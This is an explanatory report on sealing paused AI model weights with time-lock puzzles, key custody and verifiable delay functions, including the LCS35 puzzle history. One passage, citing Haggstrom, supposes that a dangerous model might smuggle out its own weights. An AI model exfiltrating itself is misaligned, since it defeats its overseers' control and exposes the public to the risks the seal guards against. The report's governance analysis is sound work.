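# Time-lock and conditional-release encryption for sealed AI model weights

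## Sealed weights and what a seal has to do

Time-lock encryption keeps data unreadable until a certain time. Conditional-release encryption keeps it unreadable until an agreed condition holds. Both ideas predate modern AI. The survey *Time-lock encryption* traces the problem to a 1993 message on a mailing list of cryptography enthusiasts, and most of the uses it lists are modest, such as sealed-bid auctions, embargoed documents and a diary locked against its own writer. In principle, an AI developer that had trained a powerful model before entering a pause in AI development could use the same methods to encrypt the model so that no one, including the developer, could run it until the pause ended. A seal consists of the encryption and the rule and mechanism that decide when the key becomes available.

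A sealed model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and predicts the next piece of text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and they hold nearly everything the model can do. Training adjusts them a little at a time over an enormous quantity of text. The largest models have trillions of them. The program around the weights is short, and a competent team could rewrite it. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can therefore run the model and train it further to remove its safeguards. A copy works exactly as well as the original. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) warns that once powerful weights reach malicious actors or the public, preventing their use becomes very hard.

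A pause can easily affect a model that already exists. *Coordinated Pausing* describes a scheme in which a developer stops certain work if its model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, other developers stop related work, and all of them resume only when certain conditions are met. Governments can also intervene. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that OpenAI restricted the release of a new model in June 2026 at the request of the Trump administration. In such cases, somebody has to decide what happens to the model's weights.

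### Deleting, guarding or sealing

The blunt option is to delete the weights. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's policy, which allows "deletion of the model and its components" as a last resort. The case for deletion is strongest when the danger is severe. In *On model weight preservation*, Haggstrom imagines a deployed model that turns out to be very good at building biological weapons. He argues that keeping its weights could be unacceptably reckless, because an outsider might steal them or the AI itself might smuggle them out.

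Deleting the weights also has drawbacks for the developer. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use, for at least the lifetime of the company. Its reasons include research on past models, users who value them, and the more speculative possibility that the models' own preferences matter morally. It also wants to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors". The promise would not cover a model that a pause stopped before any significant use. Sealing is also easier to negotiate than deletion, because a developer that expects the pause to end will give up a model for two years more readily than permanently. In the forum thread under *On model weight preservation*, a commenter proposed keeping dangerous models offline, encrypted and buried, like the remaining vials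 of smallpox, in case researchers need to study how they went wrong. The response was that this might make sense in some circumstances, but that someone might steal and decrypt the model.

A second weakness of deletion is that outsiders cannot check it. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem, because ordinary training spreads many copies across many chips and saves many intermediate versions. This problem is just as serious for sealing, which also leaves any stray copies in place.

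Developers usually guard the weights, but this is difficult. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, many people end up with access to a large model because so many teams contribute to it. The paper recommends giving each person only the access their job requires, and only for as long as they need it. This may not stop a determined state from stealing the weights. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that private companies may be unable to prevent such a theft without government help. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic gave better security for the weights as a main reason for delaying training of its next model by at least six weeks.

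Even with perfect guarding, the developer would still control its own vault. If a rival broke the pause or the board changed its mind, the developer could load and start the model that day, and the other parties to the pause would know that. A seal is meant to take this option away from the owner, which is not a goal of ordinary security.

### The cryptography a seal uses

Symmetric encryption uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. If W is the weights and K is a random 256-bit key, encryption computes a scrambled file, the ciphertext C = Enc(K, W), and decryption recovers W = Dec(K, C). The standard cipher, AES-256, is fast, and its design is public, so the secrecy depends entirely on K. There are 2^256 possible keys, or about 10^77. A machine that tried a billion billion keys every second would need more than 10^51 years to try them all.

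Anyone who can encrypt with a symmetric cipher can also decrypt. Public-key encryption uses two matched keys, so that anyone may encrypt with the public key but only the holder of the private key can decrypt. In RSA, the best-known example, the public key contains a number N = p × q, the product of two large primes, and anyone who could work out p and q from N could derive the private key. Key pairs also make digital signatures possible. The holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. Some seals open when a particular signature appears, and others rely on a signature as evidence that a condition holds.

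A hash function reduces a file of any length to a short value of fixed length, 256 bits for the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same value, and changing a single bit gives an unrelated one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same value, or to work back from a value to an unknown random input. A developer could therefore publish the hash of a sealed file and let anyone check years later that the file has not changed. Nobody could tell from the hash whether the file held a frontier model or random noise.

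The security of a seal rests almost entirely on hardness assumptions, which are unproved beliefs that particular mathematical problems take too long to solve. Nobody has proved, for example, that ordinary computers must take a long time to factor N, or that AES has no shortcut. Cryptographers trust these assumptions mainly because many capable people have attacked the problems and failed. Some assumptions have survived decades of attack, while others are recent and few people have tested them. If a seal needs several assumptions at once, the failure of any one may open it.

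### Two terabytes under a 32-byte key

Public-key methods are slow and suit short inputs, so practical systems use hybrid encryption. They encrypt the bulk of the data with a fast symmetric cipher under a fresh key K, and then protect K by some other method. For a sealed model the result has two parts:

C = Enc(K, W) and L = Lock(K).

K is the sealing key. Lock could be a puzzle that takes years of computation, a way of splitting the key among custodians, or something more exotic. Schemes for sealing a model differ almost entirely in their choice of Lock.

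The size of the model hardly matters to the seal. One trillion parameters at two bytes each take up 2 × 10^12 bytes, or 2 terabytes; *The Closing Window* puts the top open models at around 1 terabyte. The sealing key is 32 bytes, some sixty billion times smaller than the 2-terabyte model. At two gigabytes a second, encrypting that model takes about 17 minutes. A model ten times larger would need more disks and more time to encrypt, but the same lock. WikiLeaks relied on the same difference in size in 2010, when it distributed a 1.4-gigabyte "insurance file" encrypted with AES-256. Thousands of people downloaded the ciphertext. *Time-lock encryption* reports the general assumption that a few supporters held the key.

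This is convenient, but it removes the accidental protection that came from the weights' size. Two terabytes are hard to smuggle out of a data centre, and defenders can watch for a transfer that large, but a 32-byte key can be written on a slip of paper as 64 characters. Anyone who already has the ciphertext needs only the key, so the ciphertext is worth guarding too, even if the cipher is sound. A person or machine also has to generate K and handle the unencrypted W during sealing, and if that party keeps a copy of K, the strength of Lock doesn't matter.

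### Six demands

No published standard lays down what a seal for a pause must achieve. The following demands come from the situation itself.

1. No early opening. Nobody may recover the sealing key before the agreed time or condition. A thief is the familiar threat, but the developer, its government and the custodians of the key all count too, and each may have stronger motives than a thief once the pause begins to hurt.
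2. No permanent loss. When the terms are met, someone must actually be able to open the seal, even if custodians have died, companies have failed or chips have broken in the meantime.
3. Proof of what was sealed. Ciphertext looks like noise. Without some proof, a developer could seal last year's model, or nothing at all, and keep the real one.
4. No other usable copy. A perfect lock on one copy does nothing about a saved version on another server. Nor does it stop a developer that still has the data, the code and the chips from training a similar model again.
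5. Security for the whole period. An attacker can copy the ciphertext today and wait for better methods, so the encryption has to withstand the attacks of the pause's last year as well as those of its first.
6. The ability to change the terms. The parties may want to extend the pause, or end it early because the danger has passed or because they need the model for defence.

Some of these requirements conflict. Every spare copy of the sealing key makes permanent loss less likely but early opening easier. The public network drand publishes random values on a fixed schedule, which lets people encrypt files until a future date. Its operators have had to choose which of these risks to accept if the network ever closes. They could publish their private keys, which would immediately open every file locked to a later date, or delete them, which would leave those files shut until quantum computers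 can break them. drand's *What is Timelock Encryption?* says they prefer deletion, to protect privacy. That seems right for private messages, but an owner who handed over a model on the promise of getting it back would probably object.

Changing the terms is just as awkward. Whoever can shorten the period can open the seal early. Lengthening it is impossible if everything needed to open the seal is already public, because anyone who holds the old version can keep it. If the parties to a pause want to be able to renegotiate it, someone must have authority over the key, and whoever has it may act badly.

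### Time, condition or decision

People use "time-lock" loosely for arrangements with different points of failure. One kind of seal opens with the passage of time and needs nobody's later consent. A time-lock puzzle, which hides the key behind a long computation, comes closest to this, though somebody still has to run the computer. Another kind opens when a machine-checkable condition holds, such as the existence of a certain mathematical proof or a chip running approved software. With a third kind, custodians meet, consider the state of the world and decide whether to release the key.

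The labels can mislead. The WikiLeaks file sounds like a conditional seal, one that opens if something happens to Julian Assange. No mathematics watches over Assange, though. If supporters hold the key, the file opens when one of them chooses to leak it, which could happen too early or never, and *Time-lock encryption* makes that complaint about it. Encryption to a date through drand also looks automatic. Bittensor's *Timelock*, a service built on the network, advertises that nobody can open the data early, its author included. Yet the file opens because the network's members publish a signature for that moment, as drand's *Timelock Encryption* describes, and the promise holds only while too few of them collude to produce it sooner. (Bittensor also uses this mechanism to hide what it calls weights. Those are scores that participants in its network give one another, and have nothing to do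 with the parameters of a model.)

Conditions for ending a pause also involve hidden decisions. A cipher cannot test a condition like "open when the model is safe" until people have agreed on what evidence counts as safety and who certifies it. The seal then depends on the certifier.

### What exists so far

Almost none of this has been built for frontier models. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published, worked-out scheme for time-locking a frontier model's weights. The cryptography has a large literature, but applying it to a paused model is an extrapolation.

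The closest proposal is model locking, which Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) describe in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. AI chips would encrypt the weights during training, and the model would be unusable outside approved machines until an oversight body granted a key. A more advanced version would require several parties to authorise the release jointly. In both versions, release depends on a decision rather than a set time. Model locking has a large gap as a tool for a pause, because the laboratory can keep running the model internally. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge this and present locking as a way to delay deployment.

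The nearest thing in software is the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard from the company OPAQUE, which keeps weights encrypted until the receiving hardware proves that it meets conditions set by the model's builder. OPAQUE says it ran this exchange on real chips, but Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the public demonstration runs in one ordinary Python process with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The standard's purpose is nearly the reverse of what a pause needs, because it protects the builder from the customer and does not prevent the builder from using the copy on its own servers.

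Stronger hardware is still a goal. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, collected the views of more than twenty leaders and experts, who ranked designing and building a tamper-proof module for holding weights eighth in importance. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, list preventing model theft and sharing control over models as unsolved problems.

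The non-profit OpenMined set up a trial of shared control using GPT-2, whose weights had already been public for years. The UK AI Safety Institute tested a copy held by Anthropic, under an arrangement designed to keep the test data from the company and the weights from the institute. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the two sides could negotiate such rules and enforce them.

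## Time-lock puzzles: a key that takes a long computation to recover

Timothy May first posed the problem in *Timed-Release Crypto* (May, 1993). He asked how someone could send an encrypted message thirty years into the future if the message and its key were both in circulation the whole time. He was not interested in a sender who kept the key secret for thirty years, because that took no new cryptography. One use he listed comes close to a sealed model. A software publisher might put its source code in escrow and agree to release it in ten years, though May conceded that the publisher might lie.

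His own solution was to pay independent agents to hold pieces of the key without knowing what it opened. Three years later, in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) developed a version of that idea and also proposed the time-lock puzzle, which needs no agents. Anyone can view and solve the puzzle, but solving it requires running a computer for roughly as long as the creator intended.

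### Why a weak key fails

The simplest way to make a key slow to recover is to make it short. Suppose a machine can test S keys a second and the seal should last T seconds. The creator picks a key of about log₂(2ST) bits, encrypts the file and deletes the key. A search through the 2ST possible keys then finds the right one after T seconds on average. If the machine tests a million keys a second and the seal should last a year, the key needs about 46 bits.

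Rivest and colleagues credit this kind of puzzle to the cryptographer Ralph Merkle and explain why it can't reliably enforce a delay. The search can be divided evenly among machines, so a thousand of them would finish the one-year search in about nine hours, and an AI developer with 100,000 would need about five minutes. The delay is also only an average. Searching every key would take one machine two years, but the right key could be anywhere in the list, so there is a one in ten chance of finding it within the first 73 days.

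A better puzzle needs steps that each depend on the one before, so that nobody can begin a step until the previous one is finished. Rivest and colleagues compare this to pregnancy, since two women cannot produce a baby in four and a half months.

### Repeated squaring

Their puzzle uses arithmetic modulo n, which keeps only the remainder after division by n. The solver starts with a number a, squares it, keeps the remainder, squares that, and so on. After t squarings the result is a^(2^t) mod n. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so the squarings can't be divided among several computers to run at the same time. For a model with weights W, the construction works as follows.

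1. The creator picks two large secret primes, p and q, and computes n = pq and φ(n) = (p − 1)(q − 1).
2. The creator chooses the delay T in seconds, estimates the number S of squarings modulo n that a solver can do each second, and sets t = TS.
3. The creator picks a random sealing key K and encrypts the weights with it, C = Enc(K, W).
4. The creator picks a random number a between 1 and n, works out b = a^(2^t) mod n by a shortcut, and hides the key as L = K + b mod n.
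5. The creator publishes n, a, t, L and C, and erases everything else, above all p, q and K.

The shortcut in step 4 uses Euler's theorem. If a and n have no common factor, a^φ(n) leaves the remainder 1 modulo n, so adding φ(n) to an exponent of a doesn't change the result modulo n. The creator can therefore replace the exponent 2^t with the much smaller e = 2^t mod φ(n) and compute a^e mod n. For a 2,048-bit n, e has at most 2,048 bits, so the computation takes a few thousand multiplications however large t is. Without φ(n), the fastest known method is to do all t squarings. Computing φ(n) from n is as hard as factoring n, so p and q act as a trapdoor that lets anyone who has them avoid the long computation.

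A toy example shows both routes. Let p = 11 and q = 23, so n = 253 and φ(n) = 10 × 22 = 220. Let a = 2 and t = 10. The solver squares 2 ten times, subtracting multiples of 253 along the way, and gets

4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236, 36, 31, 202, 71.

The creator computes 2^10 = 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 144 when divided by 220, and then directly computes 2^144 mod 253, which is also 71. To hide a key of 100, the creator publishes 100 + 71 = 171. A solver who has reached 71 subtracts it from 171 to recover the key.

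With numbers this small, the shortcut saves almost nothing, since computing 2^144 still takes seven squarings and a multiplication. It saves more as t grows, because even for a million squarings the creator's exponent would be below 220 and the creator's work would hardly change. The toy example is also weak because its twenty-first squaring gives 4 again and the sequence repeats from there, so a solver who noticed the loop could skip ahead. Rivest and colleagues mention ways of choosing p, q and a that guarantee a long sequence, but they expect random choices to be safe in practice when the primes are large.

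With a 2,048-bit n, the three long numbers n, a and L take up 256 bytes each, so the published puzzle fits in less than a kilobyte.

### What counts as secure

Cryptographers define the security of such a puzzle by depth. The depth of a computation is the number of steps that must follow one another, and its width is the number of processors working side by side. A puzzle is secure if its secret stays hidden from any computation with a depth well below t, however wide. Abadi, Grigor and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Time-Lock Puzzles*, restate the definition as a game. An attacker picks two possible secrets, and the creator locks one of them at random. The attacker may study the public parameters for a long time beforehand, but once the puzzle appears it has less than the intended delay to guess which secret is inside. Its chance of being right must stay negligibly close to one half. (The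 definition does put a generous ceiling on the number of processors, because an attacker with no limit at all could try every value of K at once.)

Nobody has proved that repeated squaring meets this definition, partly because a puzzle has to be slow to solve and quick to make, and few known problems are both. Mahmoody, Moran and Vadhan (2011), in *Time-lock puzzles in the random oracle model*, showed that hash functions alone cannot provide the gap that Rivest and colleagues achieved, even though hashing a value a trillion times in a row also seems to need a trillion successive steps. If the creator uses only an ideal hash function, a solver with enough processors can always open the puzzle in no more successive steps than the creator's total work. The paper also shows that the creator can still have one advantage, which is being able to divide that work among many machines while the solver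 cannot.

This weaker puzzle is still practical for an AI developer, who could use 10,000 processors to make a one-year puzzle in about 53 minutes. Each processor would start from its own random value and hash it repeatedly. The developer would use the end of each chain to mask the start of the next, and the end of the last chain to mask K. A solver who has only the first starting value must work through all 10,000 chains in turn. The puzzle would take up about 320 kilobytes and would not depend on factoring, but anyone who kept the last starting value could open the seal in 53 minutes.

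A full time-lock puzzle, one that is quick to make by any measure, requires a problem that a computer can solve in t steps but that no amount of parallel hardware can solve in far fewer. In *Time-Lock Puzzles from Randomized Encodings*, Bitansky, Goldwasser and colleagues (2015) proved that such a problem is also sufficient when combined with a succinct randomized encoding, a way of scrambling a program so that whoever runs it learns only its output. The creator writes a program that idles for t steps and then prints the secret, and publishes the scrambled version. Anyone who could extract the secret early could also solve the problem early, by writing a program that solves it and prints one of two secrets depending on the answer, scrambling that program, and extracting the secret. This would contradict the assumption that the problem can't be solved in far fewer than t steps.

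This result has the advantage of not depending on squaring. But the only known way to build the encodings it needs was indistinguishability obfuscation, a very powerful form of program scrambling that requires far too much computation to use here. Bitansky and colleagues also give a version that needs only ordinary cryptography, but its puzzles grow in proportion to the delay. They point out that time-lock puzzles of any kind imply that some efficiently solvable problems cannot be sped up much by parallel computing, which was unproved when they wrote.

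Two proofs about restricted kinds of solver are better evidence that repeated squaring can't be sped up than the failure of attempts to do so. In 2020 Rotem and Segev, in *Generically speeding-up repeated squaring is equivalent to factoring*, proved that any solver that adds and multiplies modulo n without using the digits of the numbers, and that beats repeated squaring, could also factor n. This holds even if the solver prepares in advance and uses many processors. Katz, Loss and Xu, in *On the Security of Time-Lock Puzzles and Timed Commitments*, reached a similar result for solvers that can see the digits but must build every number they output by multiplying or inverting earlier ones.

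The toy example shows why a shortcut reveals the factors of n. Each multiplication can at most double the largest exponent reached, so a solver that takes fewer than t steps cannot have reached 2^t. It must have used a different exponent that gives the same result, as the creator did with 144 in place of 1,024. Those two exponents differ by 880, which is 4 × 220 and so a multiple of φ(n), and anyone who has a multiple of φ(n) can factor n.

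These proofs cover only restricted kinds of solver. Katz and colleagues show that their argument fails in a slightly looser model, where a solver need not show its intermediate steps. Their result also covers only computing the whole of a^(2^t), and they could not extend it to the stronger claim that the number looks random until someone has finished computing it. Designers can reduce this second problem by hashing the number and masking K with the hash.

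Similar assumptions have failed elsewhere. Biryukov, Fisch and colleagues (2024) found ways to reduce the delay in several functions that relied on exponentiation in finite fields being sequential. Their attack does not apply to the 1996 puzzle, which uses a different kind of exponentiation. The puzzle's assumption is still accepted, and *Optimization Modulo Integer Linear-Exponential Programs* (2025) describes it as well established and bases a hardness result on it.

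None of this theory limits how quickly a machine can do one squaring, and the best-known practical test turned on exactly that.

### The 35-year puzzle

In 1999 MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science celebrated its 35th anniversary with a time capsule of objects from the history of computing. Rivest supplied a puzzle, LCS35, whose solution would open the capsule, and he wanted it to take another 35 years to solve. In a later talk, *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, he explained how he chose the puzzle's length. He estimated that a computer of the time could do 3,000 squarings a second in Java, or 94.6 billion in the first year. He then assumed that computers would become 22% faster each year until 2012, a thirteenfold gain, and 7.5% faster each year after that, a further fivefold gain. The total was about 80 trillion squarings, modulo a 2,048-bit number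 n. At a constant 3,000 a second, they would have taken about 840 years.

Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, came across the puzzle by accident in 2015. According to WIRED's *A Programmer Solved a 20-Year-Old, Forgotten Crypto Puzzle* (2019), he replaced the Java program with a free library for arithmetic on large numbers and ran the computation on one core of his home computer. It ran day and night except during holidays and power cuts. Rivest (2019) records in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* that Fabrot finished on 15 April 2019, after three years and three months of computing. The hidden message began "!!! Happy Birthday LCS !!!".

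A second team, Cryptophage, was only weeks behind. Led by the former Intel engineer Simon Peffers, the collaboration used an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can configure for a single task. The chip ran a squaring algorithm by Erdinç Öztürk of Sabanci University that shortened the delay between squarings. The team started in mid-March 2019 and finished on 10 May.

Dividing the 80 trillion squarings by these times gives average speeds of about 0.8 million squarings a second for Fabrot's computer and about 15 million for the FPGA. The two solvers were at work in the same year, yet their speeds differed by a factor of roughly twenty. Some of that gap reflects Fabrot's modest equipment and interruptions. According to WIRED, the FPGA was about ten times as fast as a high-end processor running unoptimised software.

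The puzzle's mathematics was sound, since both solvers had to do all the squarings, but Rivest underestimated how much faster squaring would become. He said in MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* that the resources needed for one squaring had fallen "by much more than I predicted". In his talk he said the estimate was still within a factor of two, since the capsule opened after 20 years instead of 35. That comparison understates the error, because Fabrot did not begin until 16 years had passed and nobody is known to have made a serious attempt before him. At Rivest's predicted growth rates, someone who started in 2019 should have needed almost 19 years. The FPGA took two months, so the forecast was off by a factor of more than a hundred.

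Rivest published a successor, CSAIL2019, that May. Accounts of it differ. ScienceBlogs' *Ron Rivest publishes new time lock puzzle* (2019) gives t = 2^56 (about 72 quadrillion squarings), a 3,072-bit n and an expected 15 years of computing. MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* also gives "(at least) 15 years", with a target of 2034. The transcript of Rivest's talk gives 256 squarings, a 372-bit number and 50 years. A home computer could do 256 squarings in a fraction of a second, so the transcript almost certainly garbled 2^56, 3,072 and 15.

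To finish in 15 years, a solver would have to average about 150 million squarings a second, ten times the speed of the 2019 FPGA and on longer numbers. The puzzle may take less time than that. Supranational's *Evaluator ASIC Design*, a plan for a chip built only for squaring, gives a tentative target of 2 nanoseconds per squaring with a 2,048-bit n, or 500 million a second. Such a chip would finish LCS35 in 44 hours. If it could handle the longer numbers at the same speed, it would finish the successor in about four and a half years. If nobody has solved the puzzle by September 2033, the laboratory's director will open the time capsule anyway.

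### Setting the clock for a sealed model

The creator of a seal has to choose t before knowing who will solve the puzzle or on what machine. Abadi and colleagues point out that the creator must assume the most capable solver in the world, since the secret has to stay hidden from that solver too. If a developer based a two-year seal on the speed of an ordinary computer, a machine twenty times faster would open it in about five weeks.

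Setting t for the fastest machine creates the opposite problem. Suppose the parties to a pause took Supranational's target as the maximum speed and chose t so that a chip that fast would need two years. The following table shows how long others would wait.

| Solver | Squarings a second | Time for LCS35 | Time for the two-year seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrot's home computer | 0.8 million | 3.3 years | 1,300 years |
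| Cryptophage's FPGA | 15 million | 2 months | 66 years |
| Supranational's planned chip | 500 million | 44 hours | 2 years |

The owner effectively loses the model if nobody builds the chip, and the seal opens early if somebody secretly builds a better one. The parties could narrow the range of possible opening dates by building the fastest chip they can before they fix t, then running it themselves, with spares. Faster chips developed during the pause would still bring the date forward. If the best available speed doubled after one year, a two-year puzzle would open six months early.

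Rivest and colleagues were less concerned about differences in hardware speed in their 1996 paper. They thought consumer computers were within a small constant factor of the speed of anything an intelligence agency could buy, so solving times would not differ much. That may have been reasonable for general-purpose processors, but it is hard to rely on when the puzzle protects a frontier model and the solver may be a state or a company that designs its own chips.

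*Physical Time-Lock Puzzles* (2026) proposes tying the puzzle to a physical device to reduce differences in solving speed. Solving it requires repeated queries to a component whose responses depend on tiny manufacturing variations, so the device's speed limits every solver. The scheme assumes a trusted, tamper-evident enclosure, which may need active sensors. This could make the release time of a sealed model depend less on who solves the puzzle, but the parties would have to trust the enclosure, and they might lose the key permanently if the device broke.

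Rivest and colleagues suggested keeping puzzles short, with a solving time of "under a month, say", and recommended trusted agents wherever precise timing was essential. They wanted to limit the cost of keeping a workstation busy, which hardly matters for a frontier model because a few dedicated chips cost almost nothing compared with training it. A better reason to keep puzzles short is that a creator can predict the speed of next month's fastest chip far more accurately than that of the next decade's fastest chip. A series of one-month puzzles would not solve this problem, because the key would be revealed at the end of each month and whoever locked it up again could keep it.

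### A clock that anyone can run

A time-lock puzzle measures work rather than calendar time, so any time the computer isn't running adds to the delay. If nobody starts a ten-year puzzle until five years after its creation, the solution arrives in year fifteen, or slightly earlier if computers have improved. A pause agreement would therefore have to say who runs the solver, who pays for it and what happens if it fails. An interrupted solver can resume from its latest result, which is only 256 bytes long. An unnoticed error is worse, since one wrong squaring makes every later one wrong. The operators might discover the error only when the key fails to open the file, unless they have a way to check the work, such as a verifiable delay function.

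A thief who copies the encrypted weights and the puzzle can also run the computation secretly elsewhere. Fabrot told only close friends that he was working on the puzzle, because he feared that someone with a faster processor would overtake him. The puzzle had become so obscure that the laboratory's director had not heard of it when he wrote to her. His secrecy was harmless for a birthday message, but during a pause, a rival with better chips could open the model undetected, months before the parties' chosen solver.

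Even if every solver ran at the same speed, the end of the pause would release the model to everyone with a copy of the file, including people the parties would never have agreed to give it to.

Guarding the puzzle would help, but the scheme would then rely partly on guards for protection that the mathematics was supposed to provide. A developer could also split the sealing key into two random-looking halves, K = K₁ ⊕ K₂, where ⊕ combines them bit by bit and neither half alone reveals anything about K. It would lock K₁ in the puzzle and keep K₂ itself. A thief who solved the puzzle would still lack K₂, and the developer could not open the model until somebody solved the puzzle for K₁. However, the model would be unrecoverable if K₂ were lost. The developer could also refuse to hand over K₂, though in most pauses the developer is the party that wants the model back.

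### Removing the trapdoor

In the last step of the 1996 construction, the creator must erase p and q. This is usually enough for a diary or an auction bid, because the creator has little reason to cheat. In a pause, however, the creator may be the developer the seal is meant to keep out. A developer that keeps p and q can compute the key in well under a second, and erasing them leaves no evidence for an inspector to check.

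One remedy is to create n so that nobody ever learns its factors. Several parties each contribute secret random numbers to a joint computation that produces n = pq without revealing p or q to any of them. *Diogenes* (Chen, Hazay and colleagues, 2021) presents a protocol for this and tests it with up to 4,000 parties. A thousand parties produced a 2,048-bit n in under 25 minutes, with protection against participants who break the rules. The protocol stays secure even if all but one participant is corrupt, and if a cheater forces the computation to stop, the others can identify them. For a pause, the participants could be rival developers, governments and independent cryptographers, none of whom would have to trust another's promise to erase the factors.

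When n is generated jointly so that nobody knows its factors, nobody can use the shortcut to make a puzzle. Drake (2019), in *Fixed-modulus timelock puzzles*, solves this by moving the secret from n to the starting number. Suppose everyone already knows h = 2^(2^t) mod n. The creator picks a secret number s and publishes 2^s mod n as the starting number. The solver has to square it t times to reach (2^s)^(2^t) mod n. This equals h^s mod n, because the order of the exponents doesn't matter, and the creator can compute h^s mod n directly.

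In the toy example, h is 71. If s = 5, the published starting point is 2^5 = 32. Squaring 32 ten times modulo 253 gives 78, which equals 71^5 modulo 253.

For short delays, anyone can compute h by doing the t squarings once, then publish it for use in any number of puzzles. For a two-year seal, that computation would have to start two years in advance. Drake suggests that the parties who generate n should also produce h in the same joint computation, before any information about the factors is lost. They could do this for several delays at once, with t ranging from 2^52 to 2^60. At one nanosecond per squaring, the delays would range from about 52 days to 36 years.

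This removes the trapdoor in n, but whoever makes a particular puzzle still knows s, and whoever encrypted the weights has handled K. The parties could reduce that risk by sealing the model in layers, with each party in turn encrypting the file under its own key and locking that key in its own puzzle, using the shared n. Solvers could work on the puzzles in parallel, so the delay would not grow, and nobody could open the final file early unless every party had kept its key or its s. Layering would not protect against copies made before the sealing.

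Some parties might want to keep the trapdoor so that they can end the pause early. They could divide p and q among custodians who can recover them only by acting together. Opening the model early would then be as hard as corrupting enough custodians. Custodians who refused to act or lost their shares could not keep the model shut forever, as they could if they held the only key, because the long computation would still be available.

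### Paying someone else to solve it

That guarantee is useful only if somebody does the computation. Abadi and colleagues designed a system for delegating it. The owner of a puzzle hires a helper with fast hardware and deposits a payment in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that automatically pays the helper only if it delivers a valid solution before a deadline. Anyone can verify the solution with simple hash-based checks, and the locked message stays hidden from the helper. In tests with up to 10,000 puzzles, the system moved 99% of the creator's work and all of the solver's work to helpers, and the contract cost as little as 0.2 cents per puzzle.

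Earlier work on time-lock puzzles mostly considered how soon anyone could open one. Abadi and colleagues add an upper bound on when a regular solver should have finished, which accounts for the difference between the world's fastest hardware and the solver's own. The owner of a sealed model would care about this latest date at least as much as the other parties care about the earliest one.

Their system also links puzzles into a chain, so each solution contains what the solver needs to start the next puzzle. The intervals can differ, and a single machine can work through the whole chain. To release one message after 24 hours and another after 40, a server would do 64 hours of computing with separate puzzles but only 40 with a chain. A two-year seal could use a chain of 24 monthly puzzles, with the sealing key in the last. Each solution would let the parties track the official solver's progress,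 and a run of early solutions would be a warning that they had set t too low. They could not correct the remaining puzzles, but they would have months to prepare for an early opening. They would get no such warning from a secret solver, which would not publish its solutions.

The guarantee of delivery assumes a rational helper that values the payment more than anything it could gain by failing to deliver. For scheduled payments or auction bids, the deposit can easily be large enough to ensure this. But a frontier model may be worth billions, and a rival that wanted it to stay sealed could pay the helper more not to solve the puzzle. The owner's best protection would be to hire several helpers in different countries, since one honest helper is enough to solve it.

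## Verifiable delay functions: proving that the computation was done

If a helper hired to solve a two-year puzzle reports after one year that it is halfway through, the parties to the pause can't confirm this or rule out an error without repeating the year's work. A verifiable delay function (VDF) solves this problem because anyone can check its result quickly, even though it is slow to compute with many processors.

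Boneh, Bonneau and colleagues (2019) formalised the idea in *Verifiable Delay Functions*, with lotteries in mind. If a lottery derives its winning number from the day's closing stock prices, a trader who can nudge k of those at the last second can simulate up to 2^k outcomes and trade to produce the best one. If the number takes an hour to compute from the prices, the market closes before the trader knows which trades to make. A long chain of hashes would provide the delay, but anyone checking the draw would have to repeat the whole chain.

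### Three algorithms

A VDF consists of three algorithms.

1. Setup takes a security level and a number of steps t, and produces public parameters.
2. Eval takes an input x and produces an output y after t successive steps, usually with a short proof π.
3. Verify takes x, y and π and answers yes or no. Its running time depends on the logarithm of t, so doubling the delay hardly affects it.

Verify must accept every honest result. It must also be infeasible for anyone to find a wrong y that passes, so each input has only one acceptable output. The remaining property, sequentiality, is defined by a game like the one for time-lock puzzles, except that the attacker receives a random x and must have only a negligible chance of finding y in significantly fewer than t steps. The attacker doesn't have to produce a proof, because someone cheating in a lottery can profit just from learning the number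 early.

Boneh and colleagues point out that the task becomes easy if any one of these properties is dropped. If verification may be slow, a hash chain is enough. The solver can publish intermediate values so that many processors can check parts of the chain at the same time, but checking the whole chain still takes as much total work as computing it. General-purpose proof systems can certify any computation, including a hash chain, but Boneh and colleagues estimate that in practice producing such a proof takes more than 100,000 times as much work as the computation itself.

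The creator of a time-lock puzzle uses private information to hide a secret. In their 2018 talk, Boneh and colleagues listed this secret setup for each puzzle and the lack of public verification as differences from a VDF. A VDF must work on any random input, and normally nobody knows the output until someone has done the work. A developer can't use the output to mask a sealing key today, because it would first have to spend two years computing it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VORTEX*, call the two tools "related but incomparable" for this reason. Although a VDF can't seal a model by itself, it can be used to check the machine that is opening a seal.

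### Wesolowski's proof

The best-known VDFs use the same repeated squaring as the 1996 puzzle. *Efficient verifiable delay functions* (Wesolowski, 2018) shows how to prove that y = x^(2^t) mod n with a single extra number.

1. The solver does the t squarings and announces y.
2. A hash of x, y and t selects a large prime ℓ, which the solver could not have predicted before settling on y.
3. The solver divides 2^t by ℓ, which gives a quotient q and a remainder r, and publishes π = x^q mod n.
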